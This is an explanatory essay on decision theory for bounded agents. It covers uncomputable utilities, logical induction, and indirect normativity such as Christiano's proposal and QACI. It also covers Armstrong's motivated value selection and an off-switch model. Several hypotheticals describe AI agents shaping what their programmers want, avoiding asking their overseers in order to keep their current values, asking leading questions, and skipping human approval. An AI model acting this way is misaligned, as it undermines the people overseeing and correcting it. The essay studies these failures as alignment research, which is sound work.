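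One explanation is that people have no settled preference between such bets and construct one when asked. Asking them to choose draws their attention to the chance of winning, while asking for a price draws it to the amount they could win. On this view, neither answer is evidence of an earlier preference.

The reversals show that the answer can depend on the form of the question, but a biased question can still be informative. Suppose that people who would be happier with the safer bet choose it 80% of the time, and people who would be happier with the riskier one choose the safer bet 60% of the time. Choosing the safer bet is then evidence that the person would be happier with it, with a likelihood ratio of 4:3. The choice would be uninformative only if the two percentages were equal. Reversals are easiest to produce when the options are nearly equal, because a small bias is enough to change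 the answer.

On Pollock's account, an estimate is right if it matches how much the person will like her situation once she has what she chose. His traveller could construct a liking for foreign travel in answer to a question and still be miserable on the trip. This only partly answers the objection. Pollock thinks that people acquire many of their likings through conditioning, so imagining a career in detail or talking about it for an hour might change how much someone would enjoy it. Asking would then change her values as well as measure them, and she should count that change among the effects of asking.

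### When approximation is also too hard

Davis cites a 2011 result by Johan Kwisthout and colleagues showing that, for many common problems of statistical inference, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer to any fixed degree of accuracy. This undermines a common assumption in sampling models that people who can't do an exact Bayesian calculation can at least approximate it.

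Sampling can fail. Suppose someone tries to explain what she has observed by imagining situations at random and keeping those that match the facts. If there are 20 independent yes-or-no facts and each matches half the time, only about one imagined situation in a million will match them all. Better sampling methods exist, but the result cited by Davis implies that none of them works efficiently on every problem.

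Like Camara's theorems, this result concerns what a method can guarantee for every problem of a given kind. Particular problems can be much easier, especially when few of their parts interact. Approximating the best payoff also differs from approximating probabilities. Camara's greedy investor can efficiently get half of the best payoff without estimating any probabilities, because the menu lists them. Someone who must first infer the probabilities from her observations may find that harder than choosing.

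The result still makes it hard to explain human judgement by saying only that people approximate the Bayesian answer. The explanation also has to specify which problems people face and why those are among the easy ones. Davis adds that approximation isn't always the best use of limited resources. Some simple heuristics do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources, and an exact calculation sometimes takes less computation than an approximate one. He suggests that people may adapt how they represent a problem as well as how they calculate with it. Pollock's list of feature values shows how much the representation can matter, since it replaces a ranking too large for any brain with a few hundred numbers and some addition.

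## Valuing whether a button is ever pressed: a utility no program can compute

In all the earlier cases, exact evaluation takes a finite number of steps, whether it means adding up a few hundred feature values or doing a calculation that no computer could finish in practice. But there are utilities that no program can compute, however long it runs.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes an agent that can press a button on any day. The agent's utility is 10 if it presses the button, whichever day that is, and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day does no harm if the agent presses the button later, but waiting every day leads to the worst outcome. This is a simple version of what logicians call the procrastination paradox.

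### Why no program can compute it

An infinite string of digits can record the history of this world, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A utility function is computable if some program, given any such string and any margin of error, can print a number within that margin of the string's utility in finite time.

Suppose such a program existed for the button. If it is given a string of all zeros and a margin of 5, it must eventually stop and print a number between −15 and −5, having read only finitely many digits, say the first million. If it is then given a million zeros followed by a 1, with the same margin, it reads the same million digits and prints the same number. The correct value is now 10, so the error is at least 15, which exceeds the margin. Therefore no such program exists.

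The argument applies to any utility function that events can change by a large amount no matter how late they happen. A computable utility function must be continuous, which means that for every history and every margin, there is some day after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild calls the continuity of all computable functions a fundamental theorem of computable analysis.

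The utility would be computable if a press lost value with delay. Suppose a press on day t is worth 20/2^t − 10, and never pressing is still worth −10. After ten days without a press, the best remaining outcome is a press on day 11, worth about −9.99. A program allowed an error of 0.01 can then print −10 and stop.

Lopez-Wild argues that realistic agents should have computable utilities, since people, other animals and existing algorithms can probably compute no more than a computer with unlimited time could. He proves that an agent has such a utility function if its preferences between gambles obey the usual axioms and are also "computable continuous". Roughly, this means that for any simple gamble, the agent could list everything it likes better and everything it likes less.

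The agent with the button fails this condition. It values a press on any day at 10 and never pressing at 0, so it prefers a certain press on day t, however late, to an even chance of pressing tomorrow or never. It also prefers that gamble to never pressing. But the history with a press on day t is identical to the history with no press until day t, so the two become more alike as t grows. If the agent's preferences were continuous, it would therefore also prefer the gamble to a sufficiently late press.

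Someone who thinks utilities must be computable can welcome this result, because it rules out a paradox. Demski's essay is for readers who think an agent could reasonably have such a preference.

### Describing the world differently

A commenter objected that Demski had described the world badly. If only the button matters, one digit could record whether it is ever pressed, and the utility would be trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent can see only whether it presses the button on a given day, so its description must record each day's events. Putting the extra digit in front of the daily record doesn't help, because in the string 1000… the first digit would mean that the button is pressed at some point, while the zeros would mean that it never is.

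No other way of describing worlds as strings avoids the problem. Suppose every endless string of 0s and 1s described a possible world, and a program could always work out from the string whether the button is ever pressed and, if so, the day of the first press. This program would stop on every string, and any program that does so has a fixed limit on how many digits it reads. If that limit is 20, the program can give at most 2^20 different answers, or about a million. But the first press could come on any of infinitely many days, so the strings would leave out worlds where it comes on some of those days.

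### Giving utilities to events

In Demski's alternative, the agent needs only expectations about events, such as "I press the button tomorrow" and "I never press it", and a way to revise them over time. It doesn't have to value whole histories. Demski finds it much easier to believe that people have such expectations than that they have a utility function.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of this type in the 1960s. In it, an agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions. These can include propositions about what the agent itself will do, such as "I will pick up the pen", an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. Each proposition has a probability, P, and a desirability, U. If A is anything that might or might not be true when E is, the numbers must satisfy an averaging condition:

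U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

So the desirability of an event is the average desirability of the ways it could come about, weighted by how probable each way is given the event. If the agent thinks it's equally likely to press the button at some point or never, its present situation has a desirability of (10 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5)/1 = 0.

In the usual theory, worlds have utilities, and the agent calculates expected utilities from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey's theory doesn't distinguish desirability from expected desirability, because each event is made up of cases that are themselves uncertain events with their own cases. Bolker's version assumes that this division never ends, since any proposition can be split further by how some coin would land. A utility function may then have no complete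 histories to apply to.

Bolker proved that an agent's preferences determine numbers of this kind if they meet some technical conditions and two less familiar axioms. The first requires that "p or q", where p and q can't both be true, is never better than both or worse than both. The other, Impartiality, concerns how preferences reveal probabilities. Suppose p and q are both worth 0, and r is worth 10 and has a probability of 20%. If p also has a probability of 20%, "p or r" is worth 5. If q has a probability of 60%, "q or r" is worth 2.5. An agent that is indifferent between the two combinations must therefore think p and q equally probable, and the axiom requires it to stay indifferent when anything else replaces r. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

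The preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities and utilities. An agent that thinks a press 50% likely, and values a press at 10 and no press at −10, ranks every event in the same order as an agent that thinks a press 75% likely and values the two at about 6.7 and −20. This makes it difficult to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, but it doesn't affect an agent that already has probabilities of its own.

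### Updating after each day without a press

Demski shows how such an agent could handle the button. It starts by assigning probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 1/2^(t + 1) to pressing it on day t, counting from day 1. The probabilities for all the days add up to the other 1/2.

After n days without a press, the days still to come have a total probability of 1/2^(n + 1), and "never" still has 1/2. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives the probability of a press:

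1/(1 + 2^n)

The expected utility is therefore 20/(1 + 2^n) − 10.

| Days without a press | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 33.3% | −3.33 |
| 2 | 20% | −6 |
| 5 | 3.0% | −9.39 |
| 10 | 0.098% | −9.98 |

In odds form, each day without a press has a likelihood ratio of 1 : 2, because an agent that is going to press has a 50% chance of doing so on the next day. The odds start at 1 : 1 and halve with each such day. This update is as simple as the one for the tiled floor, although no program can compute the utility function. Only a press would settle the question, however many days pass without one.

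Demski notes that this agent would press the button immediately. Pressing is worth 10 for certain, and waiting is worth less if the agent has any doubt that it will press later.

### A button pressed by a random program

The sums are easy because the starting probabilities are simple. In a review of the essay, Kosoy asked how often an agent's probabilities would be this simple, and offered a different set. Someone picks a random program by flipping a fair coin for each binary digit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A program with k digits then has probability 1/2^k. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

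The probabilities for any finite number of days are still computable. Sampling the first n days is also efficient, since it takes only some coin flips and n steps of the program. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy.

Anyone who could compute the constant to any precision could also decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Suppose someone knew that the constant was below 0.70. They could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had halted. Once the total reached 0.65, they would know that no unfinished four-digit program would ever halt, because adding its probability of 1/16, or 0.0625, would take the total above 0.70. In the same way, knowing the constant more precisely would let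 them decide whether longer programs halt.

The expected utility here is 20 times Chaitin's constant, minus 10, so the agent can't compute that either. It can find a lower limit by running programs and adding up the probabilities of those that halt. A total of 0.65 guarantees an expected utility of at least 3, so the agent should prefer this machine to a certain utility of 2. If the alternative is a certain 5, the agent needs a total of 0.75, and it may have no way to tell whether more computing would ever reach that total.

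Kosoy's wider complaint was that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework leaves too much out. In Kosoy's view, a full theory would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would include proofs about how well agents do by following it. Kosoy thought Demski was relying on logical induction to supply all this, and wasn't convinced that it could.

### A market in unproved statements

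Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a statement is the price at which the agent will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems every day.

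The traders are efficient programs that choose what to buy and sell each day. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. The possible losses and gains on each day are those under every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with the theorems proved so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Like Lingamneni's restriction on Dutch books, this definition counts only losses that someone could find efficiently.

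Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever settles. Suppose deduction proves that at least one of two statements is true but never shows which. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 cents and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. To rule out this profit, the market must price the two shares at $1 or more combined, even though neither will ever pay out individually.

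Continuity matters here too, because a statement can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is always a price at which it does neither. With this rule, they prove that a program can run an unexploitable market alongside any process of deduction.

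The price of each statement settles over time, because if it kept swinging, a trader could exploit it by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. If remote digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents, which corresponds to the 10% probability that the bettor in Savage's problem needs.

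An agent can use these prices to estimate a quantity that it hasn't computed. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, it divides the range into k equal steps and averages the prices of "X is greater than i/k" for each i from 0 to k − 1. With four steps, the prices might be as follows:

| Statement | Price |
|---|---|
| X is greater than 0 | $1.00 |
| X is greater than 1/4 | $0.80 |
| X is greater than 1/2 | $0.50 |
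| X is greater than 3/4 | $0.10 |

The expected value of X is the average, 0.6. If X = 0 stands for a utility of −10 and X = 1 for a utility of 10, the expected utility is 2. Garrabrant and colleagues use one more step each day, so the estimate becomes finer over time. They require only that the quantity have a provably unique value, even if nobody can compute it. The button's value qualifies because it is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. In this version of Demski's proposal, the agent has an uncertain quantity with an expected value instead of a utility function to evaluate.

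None of this guarantees anything useful on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give every statement a probability of zero on day 23. Early on, it might price "p and q" at 12 cents and q alone at 1 cent, which would make p 1,200% likely given q if the definition didn't cap the figure at 100%. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it doesn't choose what to think about. An agent that has to act today gets more assurance from one Miller–Rabin test with a random base, which has a likelihood ratio of at least 4 to 1 on any day.

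### Where the estimates end up

Suppose the agent knows the program that controls the button, and the button is pressed if and only if the program halts. The table shows what a logical inductor would eventually estimate, assuming its deductive process proves only truths.

| Program | Probability of a press in the limit | Expected utility in the limit | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | 1 | 10 | 10 |
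| Never halts, and a proof of this exists | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Never halts, but no proof exists | Between 0 and 1 | Between −10 and 10 | −10 |

If the program halts, running it provides a proof. The last row follows because the price of a statement can't fall to zero in the limit unless its negation is provable, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. Otherwise, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never risk more than its dollar, but it would collect an unlimited number of shares, all of which might still pay out.

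So in the limit, the agent may overestimate the probability that the button is ever pressed, but it never underestimates it. The same holds for Kosoy's random program, where the estimate ends up above Chaitin's constant because it still assigns a positive probability of halting to some programs that never halt.

The estimates can still improve, because the market learns to recognise many of the programs that halt and many of those that provably don't. But no program can compute the exact utility, even in principle. A Go program can eventually compare its estimate with a final score, whereas this agent gets such a result only if the button is pressed. If its estimate for some machine settles at −4 when the true value is −10, no later result will correct it.

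### When there is no best day to press

Kosoy also objected that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. Suppose a press on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing is worth −10. Pressing a day later is always better, so no day is the best one to press. But an agent that always waits for a better day never presses, which is the worst outcome. A continuous utility function would rule this out, because never pressing would have to be worth 10, the limit of the values for later and later presses, and would then be the best policy.

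Demski replied that the agent could aim to lose only a limited amount. If it presses on day 100, it gets within 0.01 of the highest value that any policy could approach. He admitted that such limits are harder to establish for utilities than for beliefs.

Kosoy still found discontinuous utilities "strange and poorly motivated", and thought it better to understand computable ones thoroughly before generalising. In the essay, Demski also argues that a utility function over physical worlds would have to pick out people, or beauty, from a description of particles. Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem but saw no need to give up utility functions to solve it. The function could apply to the world as the agent's own concepts describe it, with physics as a more detailed model of the same world.

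Demski wants a theory that covers every preference a rational agent could have, so that it doesn't exclude some human ones by accident. He suspects people can keep working out how their different ways of seeing the world fit together without ever arriving at a fixed list of things for a utility function to apply to. He hopes the broader theory will lead to better guarantees, but says he has done nothing yet to confirm this. Kosoy would instead treat people as having preferences that change over time. Kosoy's caution seems justified for an agent that can replace the button with something computable, such as a press that loses value with delay, but it doesn't help an agent that cares whether the button is ever pressed.

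Demski concedes that such an agent could put off pressing forever if waiting has some benefit. Logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about whether a program ever halts or whether the agent will ever stop procrastinating. Suppose a press on day t is worth 2^t, never pressing is worth −10, and the agent stays 90% confident that it will press eventually. On day 10 a press is worth 1,024, but waiting seems to be worth at least 0.9 × 2,048 − 0.1 × 10, or about 1,842. The same comparison favors waiting every day, so the agent never presses.

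The agent can believe it will press the button without contradicting anything it can prove. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than any number one could reach by counting but don't make arithmetic inconsistent. In effect, the agent can expect to press the button on a day numbered by one of these.

The danger is smaller when the benefit of waiting shrinks. If a press on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and the agent keeps a 1% doubt that it will ever press, waiting is worth less than 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. A press on day 5 is worth 9.8, so the agent will press by then. Non-dogmatism should preserve some of this doubt, because a sound theory can't prove that an agent will press if it never does. But the doubt could be tiny, in which case the agent could press very late.

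There is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so Demski would judge a human-built system by what its builders think of its behaviour. If they would tell it to press the button now, it is making a mistake by waiting. He left open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

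## Valuing what long reflection would conclude

The builders who judge whether an agent is procrastinating can be wrong too, and more thought might change their minds. Many people would say they really value what they would approve of after learning more and thinking for long enough, rather than what they approve of today. If so, their utility function is the output of a process of learning and reflection that nobody has finished.

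### A fixed question with unknown answers

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky imagines programmers giving an AI system the goal "do what I want". The system's utility is 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and gets 20 units of it, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and gets 30 units of it. If X is scarce and Y is plentiful, the system scores highest by making the programmer strongly want Y. Forbidding it to change the programmer doesn't help, because even talking to people changes them.

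Yudkowsky compares two calculators. An ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, so displaying 6 would be a mistake. The other computes what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so any number it displays is correct. A system with the goal "do what I want" resembles the second calculator, because anything it makes the programmer want becomes good.

Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the ordinary calculator. "Right" names a fixed question, which includes how to keep one's friends and one's people from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things. Like the Pebblesorters, people can't write out their question in full, but they can still get the answer wrong. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's summary, in which "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed, because the question is about what would help, not what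 a person would attempt.

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky gives a simple case in which three people have a pie to divide and nothing else about them matters. "Fair" then refers to the procedure of dividing the pie into equal parts, which gives each person a third. The result depends on the number of people, which is a physical fact, and on the rule, which would give each person a quarter if there were four.

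It is hard to tell which rule a person is following. "Divide equally" and "divide in proportion to hunger" give the same answer whenever everyone is equally hungry. If someone has judged 50 such cases, both rules fit all 50 judgements equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the rules is 1:1. A case where only one person is hungry would distinguish these two rules, but countless other rules would still fit all her judgements.

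Contrary to one reply, the computation that the woman's brain carries out does not settle which of her conclusions would be mistaken. A calculator with a damaged circuit also carries out some computation perfectly. People call its output an error because they know what its designers meant it to calculate, but nobody designed a brain to compute what is right. Suppose the woman would permanently adopt equal division if she heard the argument for it first, and division according to hunger if she heard that argument first. Her present judgements don't show which result would be the miscalculation.

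### Defining utility by a hypothetical deliberation

A builder could try to avoid this problem by naming a particular process and accepting its result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values in terms of something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly.

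Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI. In outline, the proposal works like this:

1. Give a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person can deliberate.
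3. Take the utility function that the person settles on at the end.
4. Have the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility according to that function.

*Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the paper's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. Nobody has to carry out the reflection for the utility to have a definite value, just as a remote digit of π has one whether or not anyone computes it. An agent that can't run the process can still have expectations about its result. For example, it can be almost sure that the author would not end up in favour of poisoning the water supply.

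Christiano defines the answer as whatever the long reflection concludes, whereas Yudkowsky treats the reflection as very good evidence about an answer that exists independently of it. If the modelled person went mad from isolation in the second century of thinking, Yudkowsky could say that the result was wrong, but an agent using Christiano's definition would have to maximise it. The choice of environment for the reflection therefore matters a great deal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different worry, that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, perhaps because it is the easiest ethical theory to teach to an optimising program.

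Tamsin Leake's later proposal, QACI ("question–answer counterfactual interval"), starts from a person answering a question rather than from a model of a brain. The interval runs from when the person receives the question to when they record an answer, perhaps a day later. The formal goal refers to the answer they would have recorded if the question had been different. Work from one interval can continue in another, so the reflection can span a long chain of days.

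People can at least test a single interval of reflection. But suppose they test a thousand and find no serious errors. If the error rate were 0.3% per interval, they would still get this result about 5% of the time, so the tests can't confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, a chain of a thousand intervals would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one serious error. Later intervals might correct earlier errors, but tests of single intervals can't show how often.

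### What a day's thought reveals

An agent that can't run the long deliberation could run a short one, ask about easier questions, or collect people's present judgements. These tests take less effort, but how much the agent learns from each one depends on how its results relate to those of long reflection.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. The plan is worth 10 if long reflection would approve of it and −10 if not, and leaving the valley alone is worth 0. The agent starts with a 40% probability of approval, so the plan's expected value is −2. It then has a panel of people think about the plan for a day, and they approve.

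| Chance of this verdict if long reflection would approve | Chance if it would reject | Likelihood ratio | Probability of approval | Expected utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 : 1 | 86% | 7.1 |
| 60% | 40% | 3 : 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 : 1 | 40% | −2 |
| 40% | 60% | 2 : 3 | 31% | −3.8 |

The same verdict can be evidence for the plan, no evidence either way, or evidence against it. The last row would apply if the plan were of a kind that seems attractive for a day but has faults that take years to notice. The agent can't tell from the panel's discussion which row applies.

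The agent can still act by assigning a probability to each row. If it considers all four equally likely, the average chances are 60% and 40%, the likelihood ratio is 3:2, and the plan is worth 0. This is a valid Bayesian calculation, but the result depends as much on the agent's guess about the rows as on the panel.

More panels may not help. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that panels are reliable, in which case each independently agrees with long reflection 80% of the time. Otherwise, they all approve of any plan that sounds familiar, and this one does. If n panels approve unanimously, the likelihood ratio is

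(0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5) : (0.5 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.5)

| Panels, all approving | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 : 1 |
| 5 | 1.33 : 1 |
| 10 | 1.11 : 1 |
| 20 | 1.01 : 1 |

After the second panel, each further approval weakens the case for the plan. Reliable panels would sometimes disagree, so a long run of unanimous approvals suggests that the panels approve automatically. No theorem like Rabin's limits how often a group of people will repeat a mistake.

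### No finished case to learn from

The woman considering a year abroad could at least estimate her likelihoods from her own record. An agent has no record from which to estimate how often a day's thought agrees with long reflection, because no one has completed both. A logical inductor would have the same problem, since it learns from statements that deduction settles, and deduction could settle statements about what long reflection would conclude only by working through the reflection itself.

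Suppose an experiment over shorter periods shows that people's verdicts after ten weeks of reflection match their verdicts after one week 90% of the time, with reversals equally common in both directions. How well a one-week verdict predicts the verdict after 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years, also depends on how often people change their minds after week ten, which the experiment doesn't measure. If every tenfold increase in time brings the same 10% chance of reversal, the two verdicts match only 66% of the time, and a one-week approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2:1. If people never change their minds after ten weeks, the ratio is 9:1.

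Easy questions have a similar limitation. Almost everyone is confident that they would condemn torturing people for fun after long reflection, and they condemn it after a day's thought too. An agent could collect a hundred such questions and find that the short method gets all of them right, but nearly any plausible moral rule would do the same. People are confident about these questions partly because a little thought already gives a stable answer, so the questions are a poor sample of those where an agent needs help.

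Present judgements are the easiest to collect, but people sometimes construct a preference only when asked for it, so the wording of the question can affect the answer. An agent could vary the wording and give less weight to judgements that change. This would reduce one known source of error, but it wouldn't show how the stable judgements relate to what people would conclude after long reflection.

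### Doing without a final answer

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) rejects the idea that there is a single correct set of human values for a system to learn. It notes that small changes in context change which value people think they should act on. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since a fixed rule can take the context as an input, just as the rule for dividing the pie takes the number of people. But this dependence on context makes the rule harder to infer from a few examples.

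The essay reviews three ways to manage without a correct answer. The philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms think there is no fact about how much one person's gain counts against another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice thinks it matters three times as much to her as to Bob, and Bob thinks it matters a third as much to her as to him. They take turns moving their estimates towards each other until they agree. If they agree that it matters twice as much to Alice, she gets the cookie, and if half as much, Bob does. Either result is a convention that could have been different. An agent could try to predict the convention, but the convention can't be mistaken. In this respect, Alice and Bob together are rather like the self-referring calculator.

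In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. The essay's example is someone deciding how much of her income to save for retirement.

| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

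With equal weights she should save 10%, but if her future self gets half the weight she should save 15%. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves who made greater sacrifices and to future selves who share more of her present beliefs and hopes. The weights are a matter of judgement, but this approach makes calibration easier because she can write down what she expects to value next year and check it then, which she can't do with the end of a long reflection. The essay's author objects that nothing in the method makes values improve. Someone who expects to become an authoritarian has to give that future self a share of the decision.

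The third proposal, Demski's, uses quantilizers, programs that pick at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the best. People choose a task and supply several collections of question-answering programs that they consider safe, each with a way of ranking its members. The top few per cent of each collection go on to the next stage, where a program drawn from one collection proposes a new collection, a program from another ranks it, and the top few per cent go on again. The process continues until further stages make no difference, though people can always add another.

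The essay presents this as the most promising of the three, because it aims at improvement and never treats any values as final, but also as hard to build. The claim of improvement depends on programs that pass one stage being better judges at the next. This relies at every stage on the same unknown link between quick judgement and good judgement. A process can also stop changing without reaching a good result, like the Go network that rates every position at 50%.

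### Choosing an inquiry for its answer

An agent that can choose its tests might choose them for the answers it expects. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied this with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each a probability of 50% and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which is right, and it will accept their answer as correct.

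The agent should calculate the value of an action a from the worlds w that might result and the utility functions u that might be correct:

value of a = Σ P(w given a) × Σ u(w) × P(u is correct in w)

The outer sum is over worlds and the inner one is over utility functions. The last term is the important one, because what the programmers say differs from world to world. If the agent uses its present 50% in every world, it judges its later actions by its current values. If the agent asks, the result is one cake half the time, worth 0.5, and three deaths half the time, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, the result is three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

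| How the agent calculates | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It judges later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges them by the values correct in each world, and expects either answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| It does the same, but knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, the agent sensibly asks. The last row shows a subtler failure. The agent knows what the programmers would say, but if it hasn't asked, it still counts deaths as 50% likely to be right. It can therefore do better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would want to ask for the same bad reason.

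To fix this, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every action, the probability the agent expects to assign afterward to a utility function being correct must equal the probability it assigns now. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking. The agent with the tiled floor met the same condition for its probability that the floor was mostly white.

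The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is easy before it acts. It expects to make three of whatever is easy, which is worth 1.5 at even odds. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the right thing is the hard one. If it heard this, it would make only one, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Its probability for cake stays at 50% throughout, so the condition still holds. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He also describes an agent that gains nothing by either blocking or encouraging a change in its values, though such an agent has no reason to seek out a better answer.

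If values are a fixed computation, a consistent Bayesian agent meets these requirements automatically, because asking only reveals what was already true. The requirements can fail when the answer itself determines what is right, since the matter then stays open until the agent asks. Even when the answer is fixed, a bounded agent can mislead itself. Suppose a short deliberation approves 80% of the plans that long reflection would approve and 20% of those it would reject. One approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4:1. If the agent runs up to five deliberations, stops at the first approval and remembers only that approval, it will approve 67% of bad plans and nearly all good ones, so the ratio falls to about 1.5:1. Keeping a record of the failures would prevent the mistake. Armstrong lists other ways to steer an inquiry, such as asking leading questions or waiting until the respondents are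 tired.

### When a choice counts as evidence

An agent can also go wrong without consulting anyone, by treating its own choice as evidence. Suppose a plan is worth 30 if long reflection would approve of it and 0 if not, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The plan's expected worth is 15, so the agent should prefer an alternative that is certain to be worth 20. But its designer has assured it that it carries out 90% of the plans that reflection would approve and only 10% of the others. The agent reasons that its carrying out this plan would be evidence in the plan's favour, with a likelihood ratio of 9:1. It concludes that, if it goes ahead, the plan has a 90% chance of approval and is worth 27, so it goes ahead. If it believed that it never chose wrongly, it could use the same reasoning to become certain of approval without any new information about the plan.

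The designer's figures described an agent that based its choices on tests. Once the agent treats choosing a plan as evidence that the plan is good, it will carry out good and bad plans alike. The true rates for both become 100%, and the likelihood ratio of a choice falls to 1:1. A person who decides that she must love a career because she chose it makes a similar mistake, unless she chose it for reasons she has since forgotten.

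Jeffrey's theory allows this error because it values each action on the assumption that the agent performs it. The agent can avoid the error by taking its test results into account before considering the choice. If a short deliberation has approved the plan with a likelihood ratio of 4 : 1, there is an 80% chance that long reflection would approve it too, and the plan is worth 24, enough to justify going ahead. The decision to go ahead follows from that result and provides no further evidence, so multiplying the odds by another 9 would count the same evidence twice.

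In Christiano's proposal, the agent's choice might even influence which utility function the modelled person settles on, because the person could try to predict what the agent will do and take it into account. An agent that noticed this might act to make the person choose a utility function that is easy to satisfy. The agent would have no such influence if the person ignored it, so the definition could try to ensure that the person does.

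### Approximate updating about a person's preferences

All these methods require a bounded agent to keep probabilities over utility functions, and updating them by exact Bayesian inference can take far too much computation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that approximate updating is still better than ignoring the uncertainty. They consider learning what a person prefers now, which is easier than estimating what long reflection would conclude.

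In their model, a robot can carry out a new plan immediately, leave things as they are, or propose the plan to a person, who can allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the person's utility, which it has to infer from her earlier choices between pairs of options. Its prior for her utility function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. She sometimes makes mistakes because random noise affects how she sees each option. If one option's utility is higher than another's by d, she chooses it with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 1, she chooses an option that is better by 1 about 76% of the time.

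| | Robot uses one estimate of her utility | Robot keeps a probability distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Asking her is as good as the best alternative | Asking her is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Asking her is never best | Asking her is sometimes best |

Suppose a robot is considering a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and she judges such plans correctly 90% of the time. The plan's expected utility is 2. If the robot keeps only this average, asking her seems pointless, since she might wrongly stop a plan it treats as worth exactly 2. If it keeps both possibilities, it calculates that asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. Acting alone on the average therefore gives up 3 units of expected utility.

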